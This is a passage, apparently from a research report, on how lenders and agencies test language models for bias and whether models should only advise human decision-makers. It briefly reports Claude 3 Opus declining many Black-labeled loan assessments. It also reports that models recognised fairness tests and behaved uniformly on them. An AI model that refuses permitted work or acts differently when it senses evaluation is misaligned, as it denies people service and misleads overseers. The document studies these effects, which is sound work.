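A lender could reply that it can prevent these errors by giving the language model less freedom. Software would select the principal reasons from the attributions and insert an approved sentence for each. The language model would only arrange the sentences and explain unfamiliar terms. Automatic checks would compare the text with the attributions, and if the text failed, the lender would send a standard template instead. Pratama and Tseng recommend checks and a fallback of this kind. Geng and colleagues see language models as suited to restating attributions that another method has calculated.

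The evidence partly supports this approach. The copying test shows that commercial models can reproduce a list of factors almost without error, and the three checks would have stopped phi-2's text. But neither team ran the complete system on a large sample of letters, so there is no estimate of how often a current model reverses the direction of a factor's effect in prose, or how many errors the checks would miss.

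The checks also need software that can identify the claim a sentence makes. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model for a similar task, deciding whether a text cited a factor as a reason, and its answers matched those of human judges on 84% of 100 samples. The best of the eight models they tried reached 90%. A lender that allows free prose would have to expect mistakes from the checking software as well as from the model that writes the reasons. Fixed sentences mostly avoid this problem because their meanings are set in advance, but they leave little for the language model to do.

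Even a perfect check only compares the letter with the attributions. It would not detect the missing rent or a past default hidden inside a loan grade. It also would not test advice such as "pay off one credit card and you will qualify," which is a prediction about a future application. The lender could test that advice by rerunning the scorecard with the lower debt.

A template can keep a language model's stated reasons short, polite and in familiar legal terms, but the lender still has to find out whether those reasons affected the recommendation.

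## Testing recommendations by changing the file

A lender can find out whether a fact affected a recommendation by changing that fact and running the file again. This counterfactual test doesn't require access to the model's internals or trust in the reasons the model writes. Economists have long tested employers the same way, by sending out identical résumés under different names.

### How the test works

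The tester has the model separately assess two copies of a file that differ in one fact, such as the applicant's surname. Since the model's output can vary even for the same file, the tester runs each copy several times. If the model recommends denial in 19 of 20 runs of the original and 5 of 20 runs of the altered copy, the fact clearly mattered. A single changed recommendation is weak evidence when repeated runs of the original also produce both approvals and denials.

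Running the test on many files produces both a gap in approval rates and a count of recommendations that switched. Suppose a lender runs each of 1,000 files under two surnames, and the model denies 60 only under the first surname and 40 only under the second. The approval rates differ by 2 percentage points, but 100 recommendations switched. The gap measures whether the model favors one surname, and it can be zero even when many recommendations switch. The number of switches indicates how often the surname mattered, once the tester has checked how many recommendations switch when the same files are rerun unchanged.

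### The mortgage experiment

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to home loans, using 1,000 real US applications from 2022, drawn from public records. Those records omit credit scores, so the researchers added them. They made six versions of each application, each combining a score of 640, 715 or 790 with a label of Black or white for the applicant. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the most advanced models in April 2024, had to approve or deny the loan in each of the 6,000 versions and choose an interest rate.

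The researchers then estimated a regression:

approval = β₁ × credit score + β₂ × Black + loan's own constant + error

The variable "Black" is 1 for applications labeled Black and 0 for the others. Each of the 1,000 loans has its own constant, which accounts for everything that stays the same across its six versions, such as income, debts and property value. The regression therefore compares only versions of the same loan, and β₂ is the average change in approval when the label switches from white to Black.

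GPT-4 Turbo approved the Black-labeled versions 8.5 percentage points less often and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Raising the credit score by 61 points, one standard deviation, increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points. The label had about the same effect on approvals as a 120-point difference in credit score (8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61).

That conversion averages the effect of credit score across Black-labeled and white-labeled applicants, although the effect differed between them. An extra 61 points of credit score raised the approval rate by 6.7 percentage points for Black-labeled applicants but by only 1.9 for white-labeled ones, most of whom the model approved anyway. On these figures, a Black applicant would need a credit score about 77 points higher to offset the label's effect. The approval gap between the two groups was wider for weaker applications, reaching 13.3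 percentage points at a credit score of 654.

The researchers ran the same prompts on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The approval gap was 32 points for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3 model had no significant gap. The smaller Llama 3 model approved everyone. Across the models, the average gap was equivalent to about 52 credit score points. All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants.

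Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the prompt eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and shrank its interest rate gap by about 60%. An instruction to comply with fair lending law narrowed the approval gap by 6.1 points, but 4.2 of those points came from approving fewer white applicants.

An earlier draft, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), reported that the model agreed with real lenders on 92.3% of applications. Lenders had approved 92% of those applications, so a program that approved everyone would have agreed with them about as often.

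The 2025 version drops that figure and compares interest rates on 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores. Without race in the prompt, the model's suggested rates correlated strongly with the lenders' pricing. They also predicted which borrowers would fall behind on payments, but added little predictive power beyond credit scores. When the prompt disclosed the borrowers' actual race, the model suggested rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers than for others with similar credit. Bowen and colleagues found no significant racial difference in late payment that would justify the higher rates, but their estimate had a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so they could have missed a sizable difference.

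No loan officer reviewed these recommendations, so the gaps describe the advice and not final decisions. All eight models are also more than two years old.

### Results from newer models

In September 2026, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models assessed credit files, résumés and emergency patients under names associated with different races and sexes. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, enough for chance alone to produce one or two apparent gaps. After they corrected for this, none was significant. The lending results rest on only 12 synthetic credit files, and they do not rule out a small penalty when a model ranks applicants against each other.

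Where other tests of recent models find gaps, the gaps often run in the opposite direction from those in the mortgage experiment. In the loan-officer simulation by Arcuschin and colleagues, the shifts mostly favored women and minority applicants by a few points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found a similar reversal in hiring. Of the 14 models it tested, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, only one favored white-sounding names.

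Small open models can still have large gaps in denial rates between neighborhoods. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied in neighborhoods with large minority populations. A second version of each application replaced the neighborhood data with figures from a mostly white area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three denied the minority-neighborhood versions more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York.

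The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost no gap in denials, but its reasons for them differed by neighborhood. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighborhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51% of the Hispanic-neighborhood versions and 8% of the white-neighborhood ones. A lender that compared only approval rates would have missed this difference. "Other" also does little to help an applicant correct an error.

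Instructions against bias were less reliable than in the mortgage experiment. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore neighborhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. These results may not carry over to a lender's system. Agarwal and colleagues did not use the chat format the models were trained on, and this can affect how closely a model follows instructions. Their prompts also lacked credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighborhood.

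A model can also pass the test under one prompt and fail it under another. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) ran 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications through Gemma 3 12B and found that switching between Black- and white-associated names made no difference to approvals. Inside the model, though, the names produced distinct patterns of activity, and amplifying that difference reversed nearly all the decisions in some tests. A second language model could also rewrite the prompt so that Gemma treated applicants with Black-associated names worse. A lender that changes its prompt after a successful test should therefore run the test again.

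Results can change even if the lender edits nothing. When Bowen and colleagues repeated their main experiment in July 2024, three months after the original, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points. Random variation is unlikely to explain the increase, because another run that month at a higher temperature setting gave a gap of 12.9 points. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports a similar change in an experiment on funding for company founders. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders with elite backgrounds grew by about €34,000, while the other four models tested did not change significantly.

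### Names, places and impossible files

Lenders rarely put an applicant's race in a prompt, but a file usually contains facts that correlate with race, called proxies. Bowen and colleagues tested two proxies on GPT-4 Turbo with the same 1,000 loans.

| What the prompt contained | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Distinctively Black or white name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
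| City with the state's highest or lowest Black share | 0.3 points (not significant) | 0.06 points |

A name is a weaker signal of group membership than a label, and it may also suggest social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare cues for the same group. The cues' effects on the models' responses only partly overlapped, and the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A lender that tests only surnames therefore learns little about the effect of addresses or writing style.

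A test that changes only the name also misses any disadvantage that comes through the rest of the file. On the approved loans with real credit scores, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers even when the prompt omitted race. Differences in credit score, debt and loan size relative to the home's value accounted for most of that gap. A test that holds those facts fixed cannot detect the gap. Whether the gap is fair depends on whether the lender should weigh those facts as it does.

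Changing one fact can also make a file impossible. If a tester raises an applicant's income but leaves her debt-to-income ratio unchanged, the model may react to the contradiction instead of the income. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) suggests changing related facts together, such as income and career, to keep the altered case realistic, but the test then measures their joint effect. Agarwal and colleagues faced this trade-off when they varied the neighborhood. Their paired versions differed in both the area's minority share and its relative income, although they kept the incomes within 10% of each other.

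### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because the prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four profiles that were identical except for names associated with different races, and asked for a ranking that could include ties. The models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

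The models also tied every set of profiles that differed only in a hobby or a similarly trivial detail, so this result does not necessarily mean they were hiding a preference. Equal treatment is the correct answer for otherwise identical applicants, but such a test cannot show how a model treats applicants who differ in several ways, as real ones do.

The researchers therefore varied the quality of the profiles and balanced the names across them, so that no single prompt looked like a test. Only 2% of the models' descriptions then mentioned fairness or bias, and there was still no significant racial gap. But applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions in the rankings, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference the researchers measured there. A lender that tests rankings has to shuffle the list, or it may mistake an effect of list order for an effect of race.

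In the mortgage experiment, Claude 3 Opus declined to assess about a quarter of the applications labeled Black, often objecting to the mention of race, but it assessed nearly all of those labeled white. An analysis that leaves out refusals would miss this difference.

### Ranking homeless households in "Street-Level AI"

Counterfactual tests are hard to interpret when the model gives inconsistent answers about an unchanged file. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) measured this inconsistency using records from homeless services in St. Louis. Agencies there score each household's vulnerability with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. Caseworkers are supposed to use the scores when assigning scarce housing, but they also exercise judgment.

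The researchers used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, which they could run without sending confidential records to an outside company. They gave each model the questionnaire answers of two households at a time and asked which household should have priority for transitional housing. They repeated this for about 40% of all possible pairs and combined the results into a full ranking. They ran the whole process twice for each model. In the table, 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

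| Rankings compared | 325 single adults | 698 families | 561 young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first and second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first and second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and VI-SPDAT score | −0.18 and −0.19 | −0.07 and −0.20 | −0.15 and −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT score | 0.12 and 0.07 | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

So a household's place in line depended heavily on which run an agency used. Some of the variation may come from comparing a different sample of pairs each time. The answers that influenced the rankings also changed between runs. For example, living in a car had a slightly negative weight in one of Llama's rankings of families and a positive weight in the other.

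The weak agreement with official scores is less surprising, because the prompt mentioned need and available resources but did not include the scoring rules. Critics also consider the VI-SPDAT itself biased and too simple. Still, Llama had a slight tendency to give lower priority to households that the official score rated more vulnerable.

Pokharel and colleagues also checked the rankings against who received intensive housing help. They calculated how often a ranking placed a household that received help above one that did not. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 69%, Llama about 62% and DeepSeek 52% or less. For families and young people, every ranking, including the official ones, scored between 51% and 57%. Who gets help also depends on which housing is available, so no ranking could have predicted it perfectly.

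In a simpler experiment, eight mostly larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each judged ten fixed pairs of households ten times. Each model was fairly consistent when judging the same pair, but the models disagreed about priorities. When given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven models favored the household with the lower risk, while GPT-3.5 favored the household with the higher risk. An agency that switched models could therefore unintentionally change its policy on whom to help.

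All these models are now old, but newer studies of other subjects also find some inconsistency. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare scenarios to 19 model configurations ten times each. On five- or seven-point scales, the typical configuration repeated its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) asked a model twice which party each of 6,022 people should support. The model named the same party both times for 85% of them, while each party's share barely changed. If a lending model behaved the same way, its approval rates could look stable even though many applicants would get a different answer on a second run.

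### Several ways to reverse one denial

An average gap also doesn't show which applicants were affected. In the mortgage experiment, GPT-4 Turbo denied about 13% of the Black-labeled applications and 4% of the white-labeled ones. So for at least about two-thirds of the Black-labeled denials, the model approved the same loan under the white label. To identify those loans, a lender would have to test each denied file.

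Even then, the test may not single out one reason. The invented scorecard from earlier shows why, since its results are exact. The applicant has a debt ratio of 45%, one missed payment and three years in her job. Her estimated chance of default is 27%, above the lender's cutoff of 20%.

| Single change | New chance of default | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio of 30% | 17% | Approve |
| No missed payment | 18% | Approve |
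| Seven years in job | 19.8% | Approve |

Either lowering her debts or removing the missed payment is enough to reverse the denial, so neither is the only reason for it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends giving people several such alternatives, partly because there is more than one way to decide which altered file is closest to the original.

The test can also fail to find any reason. Suppose another applicant has a debt ratio of 60%, three missed payments and three years in the job. Cutting only the ratio, to 30%, leaves a 35% chance of default, and removing only the missed payments leaves a 29% chance, so the lender denies the loan in both cases. Making both changes lowers the chance to 11%, and the lender approves the loan. A tester who changed one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

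Regulation B's standard for giving reasons differs from the counterfactual test. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that a creditor must disclose every principal reason, but that the law defines such reasons less precisely than computer scientists define counterfactuals. For the first applicant, the lender should list both her debts and her missed payment.

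Her three years in the job are more than the typical applicant's two and counted slightly in her favor, though she would have received the loan with seven. A test that raised the figure to seven would therefore seem to support the misleading letter that attributed the denial to her short time in the job. To avoid this mistake, the lender can change each fact to a typical applicant's value, and change several facts together when no single change reverses the denial.

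## Arguments for and against limiting models to advice

Many lawyers and researchers conclude that a person should make the decision and the language model should only advise, because the model's recommendations are hard to explain reliably. They give several arguments for this limit, most of which hold only if the reviewer does more than sign off on the recommendation.

### True reasons need a human decision-maker

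One argument for advisory use starts from the duty to give reasons:

1. An institution that refuses a loan or a benefit must give its true reasons.
2. Nobody can reliably trace a language model's recommendation to the facts that produced it.
3. A person who makes the decision can say why she made it.
4. Therefore a person must make the decision.

Posner and Saran come close to this position in *Judge AI* (2026), a study of language models as appeal judges. They ask whether anyone can trust AI to explain its decisions correctly, and find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting AI judges whose opinions don't describe how they decided. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a similar complaint about opaque predictive models in 2019, but she argued that institutions should use models simple enough for people to read. The first two premises therefore don't show that a person should decide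 unless the third also holds.

The third premise is the weak one. Suppose a lender shows a borderline file to 100 loan officers with a model's recommendation to deny, and 75 deny the loan. It shows the same file to 100 similar officers with a recommendation to approve, and 20 deny it. If the advice never pushes an officer toward the opposite decision, the recommendation determined the outcome for 55 officers in every 100. Those officers might all give "missed payment" as the reason for refusal. But both groups saw the missed payment, so it cannot explain why these officers denied the loan after one recommendation and would have approved it after the other. To explain that, the lender has to find out why the model recommended denial, which, according to the second premise, it cannot reliably do.

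The argument for limiting models to advice supports a narrower rule. It justifies relying on an officer's reasons for refusing an application when she examined the evidence and would have refused without the model's recommendation. If she just adopted the recommendation, the refusal is still not fully explained, and her signature hides this.

The problem is less serious in a benefit appeal. Regulation B requires a creditor to disclose the factors it actually considered, whereas a benefits ruling must be based on evidence from the hearing. Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted. A referee can likewise adopt a model's draft without knowing why the model wrote it, provided she checks each finding against the transcript and agrees with the reasoning.

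In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) reject the demand that a model's workings be explained. They point out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, and rely on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a license. They would authorize an AI system for one specific use if it met six conditions: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, a named accountable party, a way for people to contest results, and a procedure for withdrawing it. Failing any one condition would block the system, however well it did on the others.

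The comparison with licensed surgeons is a good argument against banning opaque models outright. It is less useful to a lender writing a denial letter, which has to explain a single refusal, because a surgeon's license covers thousands of operations. Konrad and colleagues include reasons and appeals under contestability, and they cite adverse action notices as proof that people can contest opaque decisions. But a notice helps only if its reasons are accurate, so their proposal still needs a way to establish what the reasons were.

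### Someone has to answer for the decision

The responsibility argument appears on a training slide attributed to IBM and dated 1979: a computer cannot be held accountable, so it must never make a management decision. The premise is true, since nobody can fine or dismiss a language model. But the conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that only the person who makes a decision can be held accountable for it.

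Lending law can hold institutions and individuals accountable for decisions they don't make themselves. A creditor is liable under ECOA for its scorecard's refusals, and Britain's accountability rules apply even to senior managers who never see a loan file. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from an international body that coordinates financial authorities, similarly accepts that machines may do most of the active monitoring of AI agents but holds that institutions and individuals remain accountable.

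A better version of the argument is that a loan officer who has to defend each refusal may have more incentive to read the file carefully than a manager who sees only monthly totals. This works if she has the time to read it and the authority to disagree. If she has neither, she becomes responsible for errors she could not prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the case of the missing rent, the lender could blame the officer who signed, even though the software gave her the wrong income figure and her manager allowed her five minutes per file.

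### Discretion and the "Judge AI" experiments

Another argument for limiting models to advice is that no set of rules can cover every person's circumstances, so a fair decision sometimes requires judgment about facts the rules leave out. If models cannot exercise that judgment, a person has to decide.

Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, conclude that language models cannot and should not replace decisions by front-line staff in social work. They worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency to test whether Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, and a program that sorts text by topic could track families' progress in caseworkers' notes. The tools could help flag progress and deviations from a family's plan, but they missed the kinds of cases that called for a social worker's trained judgment, which were the ones where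 staff most wanted help. These results support "cannot" for the tools tested, but "should not" is a separate claim, because a better model might recognize the difficult cases.

Posner and Saran tested whether a model would bend the law for a sympathetic person. They reused an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges, and later 91 law students, decided a simulated war crimes appeal. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether he could be guilty without directing his help specifically toward the crimes. In some versions he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in others he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent in the file also varied, supporting either the conviction or its reversal.

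The researchers ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 25 times on each of the four versions. The model and the judges differed most when the precedent supported the conviction. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |

The judges were split among four versions, so each of their percentages is based on few people. But in a regression on all the versions, the estimated effect of an unsympathetic defendant on the judges was a statistically significant 35 percentage points. GPT-4o and the students showed no significant effect, and both followed the precedent much more closely than the judges did.

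The model did better if the goal is for officials to apply the law as written. The defendant's likability had no bearing on the legal question, at least as Spamann and Klöhn designed the case. Similarly, a food assistance claimant who is rude to her caseworker should receive the same amount as a polite one with the same income, and a decision-maker who ignores manners protects her from receiving less.

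Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite reading. Judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would produce a bad result, and this flexibility can keep the law tolerable. Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o decided like the students, and that few people think students make better judges than professionals. But that argument assumes that experience improved the judges' decision in this case. Experience may also make people more confident about setting the law aside. Posner and Saran acknowledge that no objective standard can show who decided better. They also note that a judge could reasonably have treated remorse as evidence about the general's state of mind, which would make it legally relevant.

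GPT-4o was hard to steer toward leniency. When the researchers told it to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the general's later good works and then dismissed them. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, who weighs policy and morality as well as rules, it upheld the sympathetic general's conviction every time and used moral arguments to defend the precedent. An agency could not have relied on instructions to make this model use discretion.

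Posner and Saran repeated the test with later models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, usually at two temperature settings. Of the eight setups that could process the full documents, three favored the sympathetic general, one favored the unsympathetic general, and four showed no effect. GPT-4.1 favored the sympathetic general at one temperature but not at the other. If a model's leniency depends on temperature, which controls how random its output is, that leniency is not a judgment about the person.

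Posner and Saran suggest that the older models missed the sympathetic details because they worked from summaries. That is doubtful for GPT-4o, because the details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which it received in full. The researchers shortened only the precedent and the trial judgment.

The experiment also leaves out the kind of discretion that matters most in benefit cases. The warehouse worker quit because he had no childcare at night, and in many states that is legally relevant because the test includes whether he had good cause. A model that ignores irrelevant facts is not necessarily good at weighing relevant ones. German administrative law allows a fully automated ruling only where a statute permits it and the law leaves no discretion or room for assessment. Under that principle, a model could calculate a food assistance amount from verified income, but a person would decide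 whether someone had good cause to quit.

### The applicant's chance to be heard

People may want to put their case to someone who can change the result. One argument for limiting models to advice is that people have a right to be heard before a serious loss, and that being heard means another person considers what they have said. On this view, a person must decide, even if a model would reach the same result. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson made a related argument in 2019, that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A model doesn't meet this condition, because unlike a caseworker it will never need unemployment benefits.

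This argument depends on what the reviewer does, not on the model's accuracy, so better models will not refute it. Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually centers on the official who uses the system, and asks whether the person affected can still understand, question and reshape the decision. A loan officer who reads only the model's summary has formal authority over the application but has not heard the applicant. If the summary omits the applicant's explanation for a missed payment, no person has considered that explanation.

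One reply is that a hearing can come after the decision, as *Mathews* allowed for disability benefits. A lender can similarly offer reconsideration. For a family that needs food assistance this month, a later hearing is a poor substitute for an earlier one, though someone refused a second credit card can more easily wait.

### One mistake in thousands of files

One argument for limiting models to advice is that a model tends to repeat its mistakes, while different caseworkers make different ones, so a hidden error in a model does more harm the more files it handles. Suppose an agency uses one model for 40,000 applications a year, and the model misreads a type of pay stub that appears in 1% of them. It will get up to 400 households' incomes wrong. A caseworker who misreads the same type of pay stub and handles 500 files a year would affect about five. On this view, a person should check every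 file.

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one error across many cases without using a language model. It estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and the government raised hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts before abandoning it. Errors can also repeat across institutions: if several lenders use the same software, they could all misread an applicant's lease in the same way. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method.

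But a repeated error is also easier to find and repair. An agency that discovers the pay stub problem can search for every affected file and run it again, which it can't do for the scattered mistakes of 80 caseworkers. Reviewing every file individually is also an inefficient way to discover the pattern. If those 400 files are divided equally among 80 reviewers, each reviewer sees five a year among 500 files and may treat each as an isolated slip. Testing a sample of files against the original documents would expose the pattern sooner. The argument therefore supports monitoring the whole system more than it supports requiring a signature on every decision.

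### Human reasons and human accuracy

Opponents of the limit point out that people are also poor at explaining themselves. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy influenced the judges' decisions as a group, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. They cited the statute and precedent, as GPT-4o did. About a tenth of the judges also chose a result that contradicted their own explanation, apparently by mistake, while GPT-4o never did. The judges had only an hour and the sample was small, so that error rate may not apply to ordinary courts.

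This weakens the explanation argument further, because it suggests that a person's stated reasons can be unfaithful even when she has no model to follow. But it doesn't show that models are better. Posner and Saran report that the general's character did affect GPT-4o's answers when they asked it to assess the trial court as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge. It agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic general, the reverse of the judges' pattern, and its written reasons didn't mention sympathy either. A lender can at least test a model by changing one fact and running the file many times, which wouldn't work with a loan officer because she would remember the file.

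Another objection to limiting models to advice is that if a model is much more accurate than the people it advises, each override is more likely to do harm. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined bail decisions in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. A predictive model given the same information estimated that risk better than the judges did. The researchers estimated that following the model could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

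The arithmetic for a decision between approval and denial is simple:

net gain from overrides = wrong recommendations corrected − right recommendations spoiled

Suppose a model makes the right recommendation on 900 of 1,000 files. Reviewers override it 60 times, correcting 25 errors and reversing 35 good recommendations. The final decisions are right on 890 files, 10 fewer than if reviewers had always followed the model. Overrides raise accuracy only if the model was wrong in more than half of the files that reviewers changed. Because the model is wrong in 10% of all files, errors must be more than five times as common in the files reviewers change as in the full set. Officers can meet that standard when they override because they found evidence the model missed, such as a lease, but probably not when they override because they dislike the model's tone.

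Counting every error equally may be the wrong standard. If an agency considers a wrongful denial three times as bad as a wrongful approval, a reviewer should reverse a recommended denial whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 25%. This policy could be right even if it lowers the accuracy rate.

The bail result also applies poorly to credit and benefit decisions. It came from a predictive model with a single, measurable outcome, and Posner and Saran add that the judges were partly considering other things, such as the seriousness of the crime. Lenders can similarly measure default, but only for loans they approved. Benefit agencies often have no later event that would show whether a finding of good cause was right. Nobody has shown that language models predict default better than the models lenders already use. Where the accuracy objection is sound, it usually supports using a scorecard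 or a tree ensemble rather than a language model.

### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies and argued that human oversight can make matters worse. In Green's view, people cannot reliably do the job the policies give them, such as spotting a system's errors. Because the policies are written as if they can, officials feel safe adopting algorithms that they would otherwise have to justify or reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved the decision.

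The evidence for the first step came mainly from predictive models, before agencies began using today's language models. Studies would have to measure how often reviewers follow wrong advice from each kind of system. The second step is about politics and management, and it applies equally to language models. An agency that bought a model with a 15% error rate could tell legislators that a trained caseworker reviews every case, and the legislators might never ask how many errors those caseworkers catch.

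Green proposes reversing the burden of proof rather than removing human oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and could reject it.

A defender of advisory use can answer that weak review still catches some errors. If caseworkers catch 20 of every 100 wrongful denials, 20 households are better off than under full automation. This holds if the agency would use the model either way. Green's objection applies when the agency would have rejected the model without the promise of review. Advisory use should then be compared with the old process, in which caseworkers working alone might have approved many of the other 80 households.

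### What financial regulators said in 2026

Financial stability officials have raised related doubts. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms had told the Bank of England their usual controls were under strain as generative AI moved into core processes. The firms know their own operations, but they would also save money if regulators required less review.

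By May, officials were also expressing doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability. On this view, having a person approve each output does not by itself show that anyone at a bank controls the whole process.

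In a June speech on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a person to check every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic," according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. The speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), covered cyber risk, markets and payments. An agent may take thousands of actions an hour in those markets, but a mortgage decision can wait a day for someone to read the file, so her remark is weak evidence against human review of loan denials.

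The Financial Stability Board's June draft gives a more detailed standard, under which oversight is meaningful when reviewers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, as opposed to "tick-the-box" compliance. The draft suggests that human approval of every decision may suit uses in which accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving health insurance claims. It lists appeals against AI-enabled loan denials as another form of oversight. For AI agents, it recommends investigating reviewers who approve every recommendation unchanged, since this may mean they are rubber-stamping. It could also mean that the agent's recommendations are good, so a bank would have to check some of the approved cases to tell the difference.

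The board published its final guidance, which isn't binding, on October 15. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the board called for more intensive oversight of agents in higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that make an agent seek human approval. The board also dropped a recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that they don't reason like humans. So by the fall, officials who had doubted routine approval in the spring still wanted firms to use human oversight where the risk is greatest.

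### Three alternatives to advisory use

Besides advisory use and unsupervised automation, an institution can limit the model to an earlier step or divide the decisions by outcome.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory use | Recommends an outcome | Make every decision |
| Extraction plus rules | Finds facts for a scorecard or rule engine | Check the facts and handle exceptions |
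| Automatic approvals | Approves clear cases | Decide every possible denial |
| Automation with appeal | Approves and denies | Hear appeals |

In extraction plus rules, the language model fills in fields such as income and debts, and a scorecard or a program containing the benefit rules computes the result. This is close to what Rudin recommends, because people can read the step that decides the outcome. The lender can calculate the exact contribution of each field without asking the language model for reasons.

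The model can still extract fields incorrectly. If it extracts each field correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five fields right in about 90% of files (0.98⁵) and all ten right in about 82%. Not every error changes the outcome, but the missing rent did. However, a person can check a field much more easily than a recommendation. "Monthly income: $4,000, from pay stubs on pages 12 to 14" is either right or wrong. The lender could also send that figure to the applicant before deciding. She would see at once that it left out her rent, so she would have a better chance to be heard than if she received a notice about "excessive obligations."

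Limiting a model to extracting facts fails when a relevant fact doesn't fit in a form field. A model can extract the date a warehouse worker quit, but if it also fills in "good cause: no," it has made the decision while appearing only to copy facts. An agency can prevent this by letting the model fill in only facts that someone could verify in a document and leaving legal conclusions to a person.

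Automatic approval lets staff focus on possible denials, where mistakes hurt applicants most. If a model approves 700 of 1,000 applications, loan officers can spend their time on the other 300. German data protection law similarly lets an insurer decide automatically if it grants what the customer asked for. But mistaken approvals can also hurt applicants, because a borrower can default on a loan she should never have received, and a family has to repay benefits it was not owed. SNAP's staffing rules don't allow automatic approval.

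Under this design, the reviewer also knows before she opens a file that the model did not approve it, which amounts to advice to deny. The lender could reduce that effect by mixing in some files that the model would have approved. It should also compare automatic approvals across groups of applicants. If the model approves more men than women with similar finances, women will wait longer and face more scrutiny, even if the officers treat everyone fairly.

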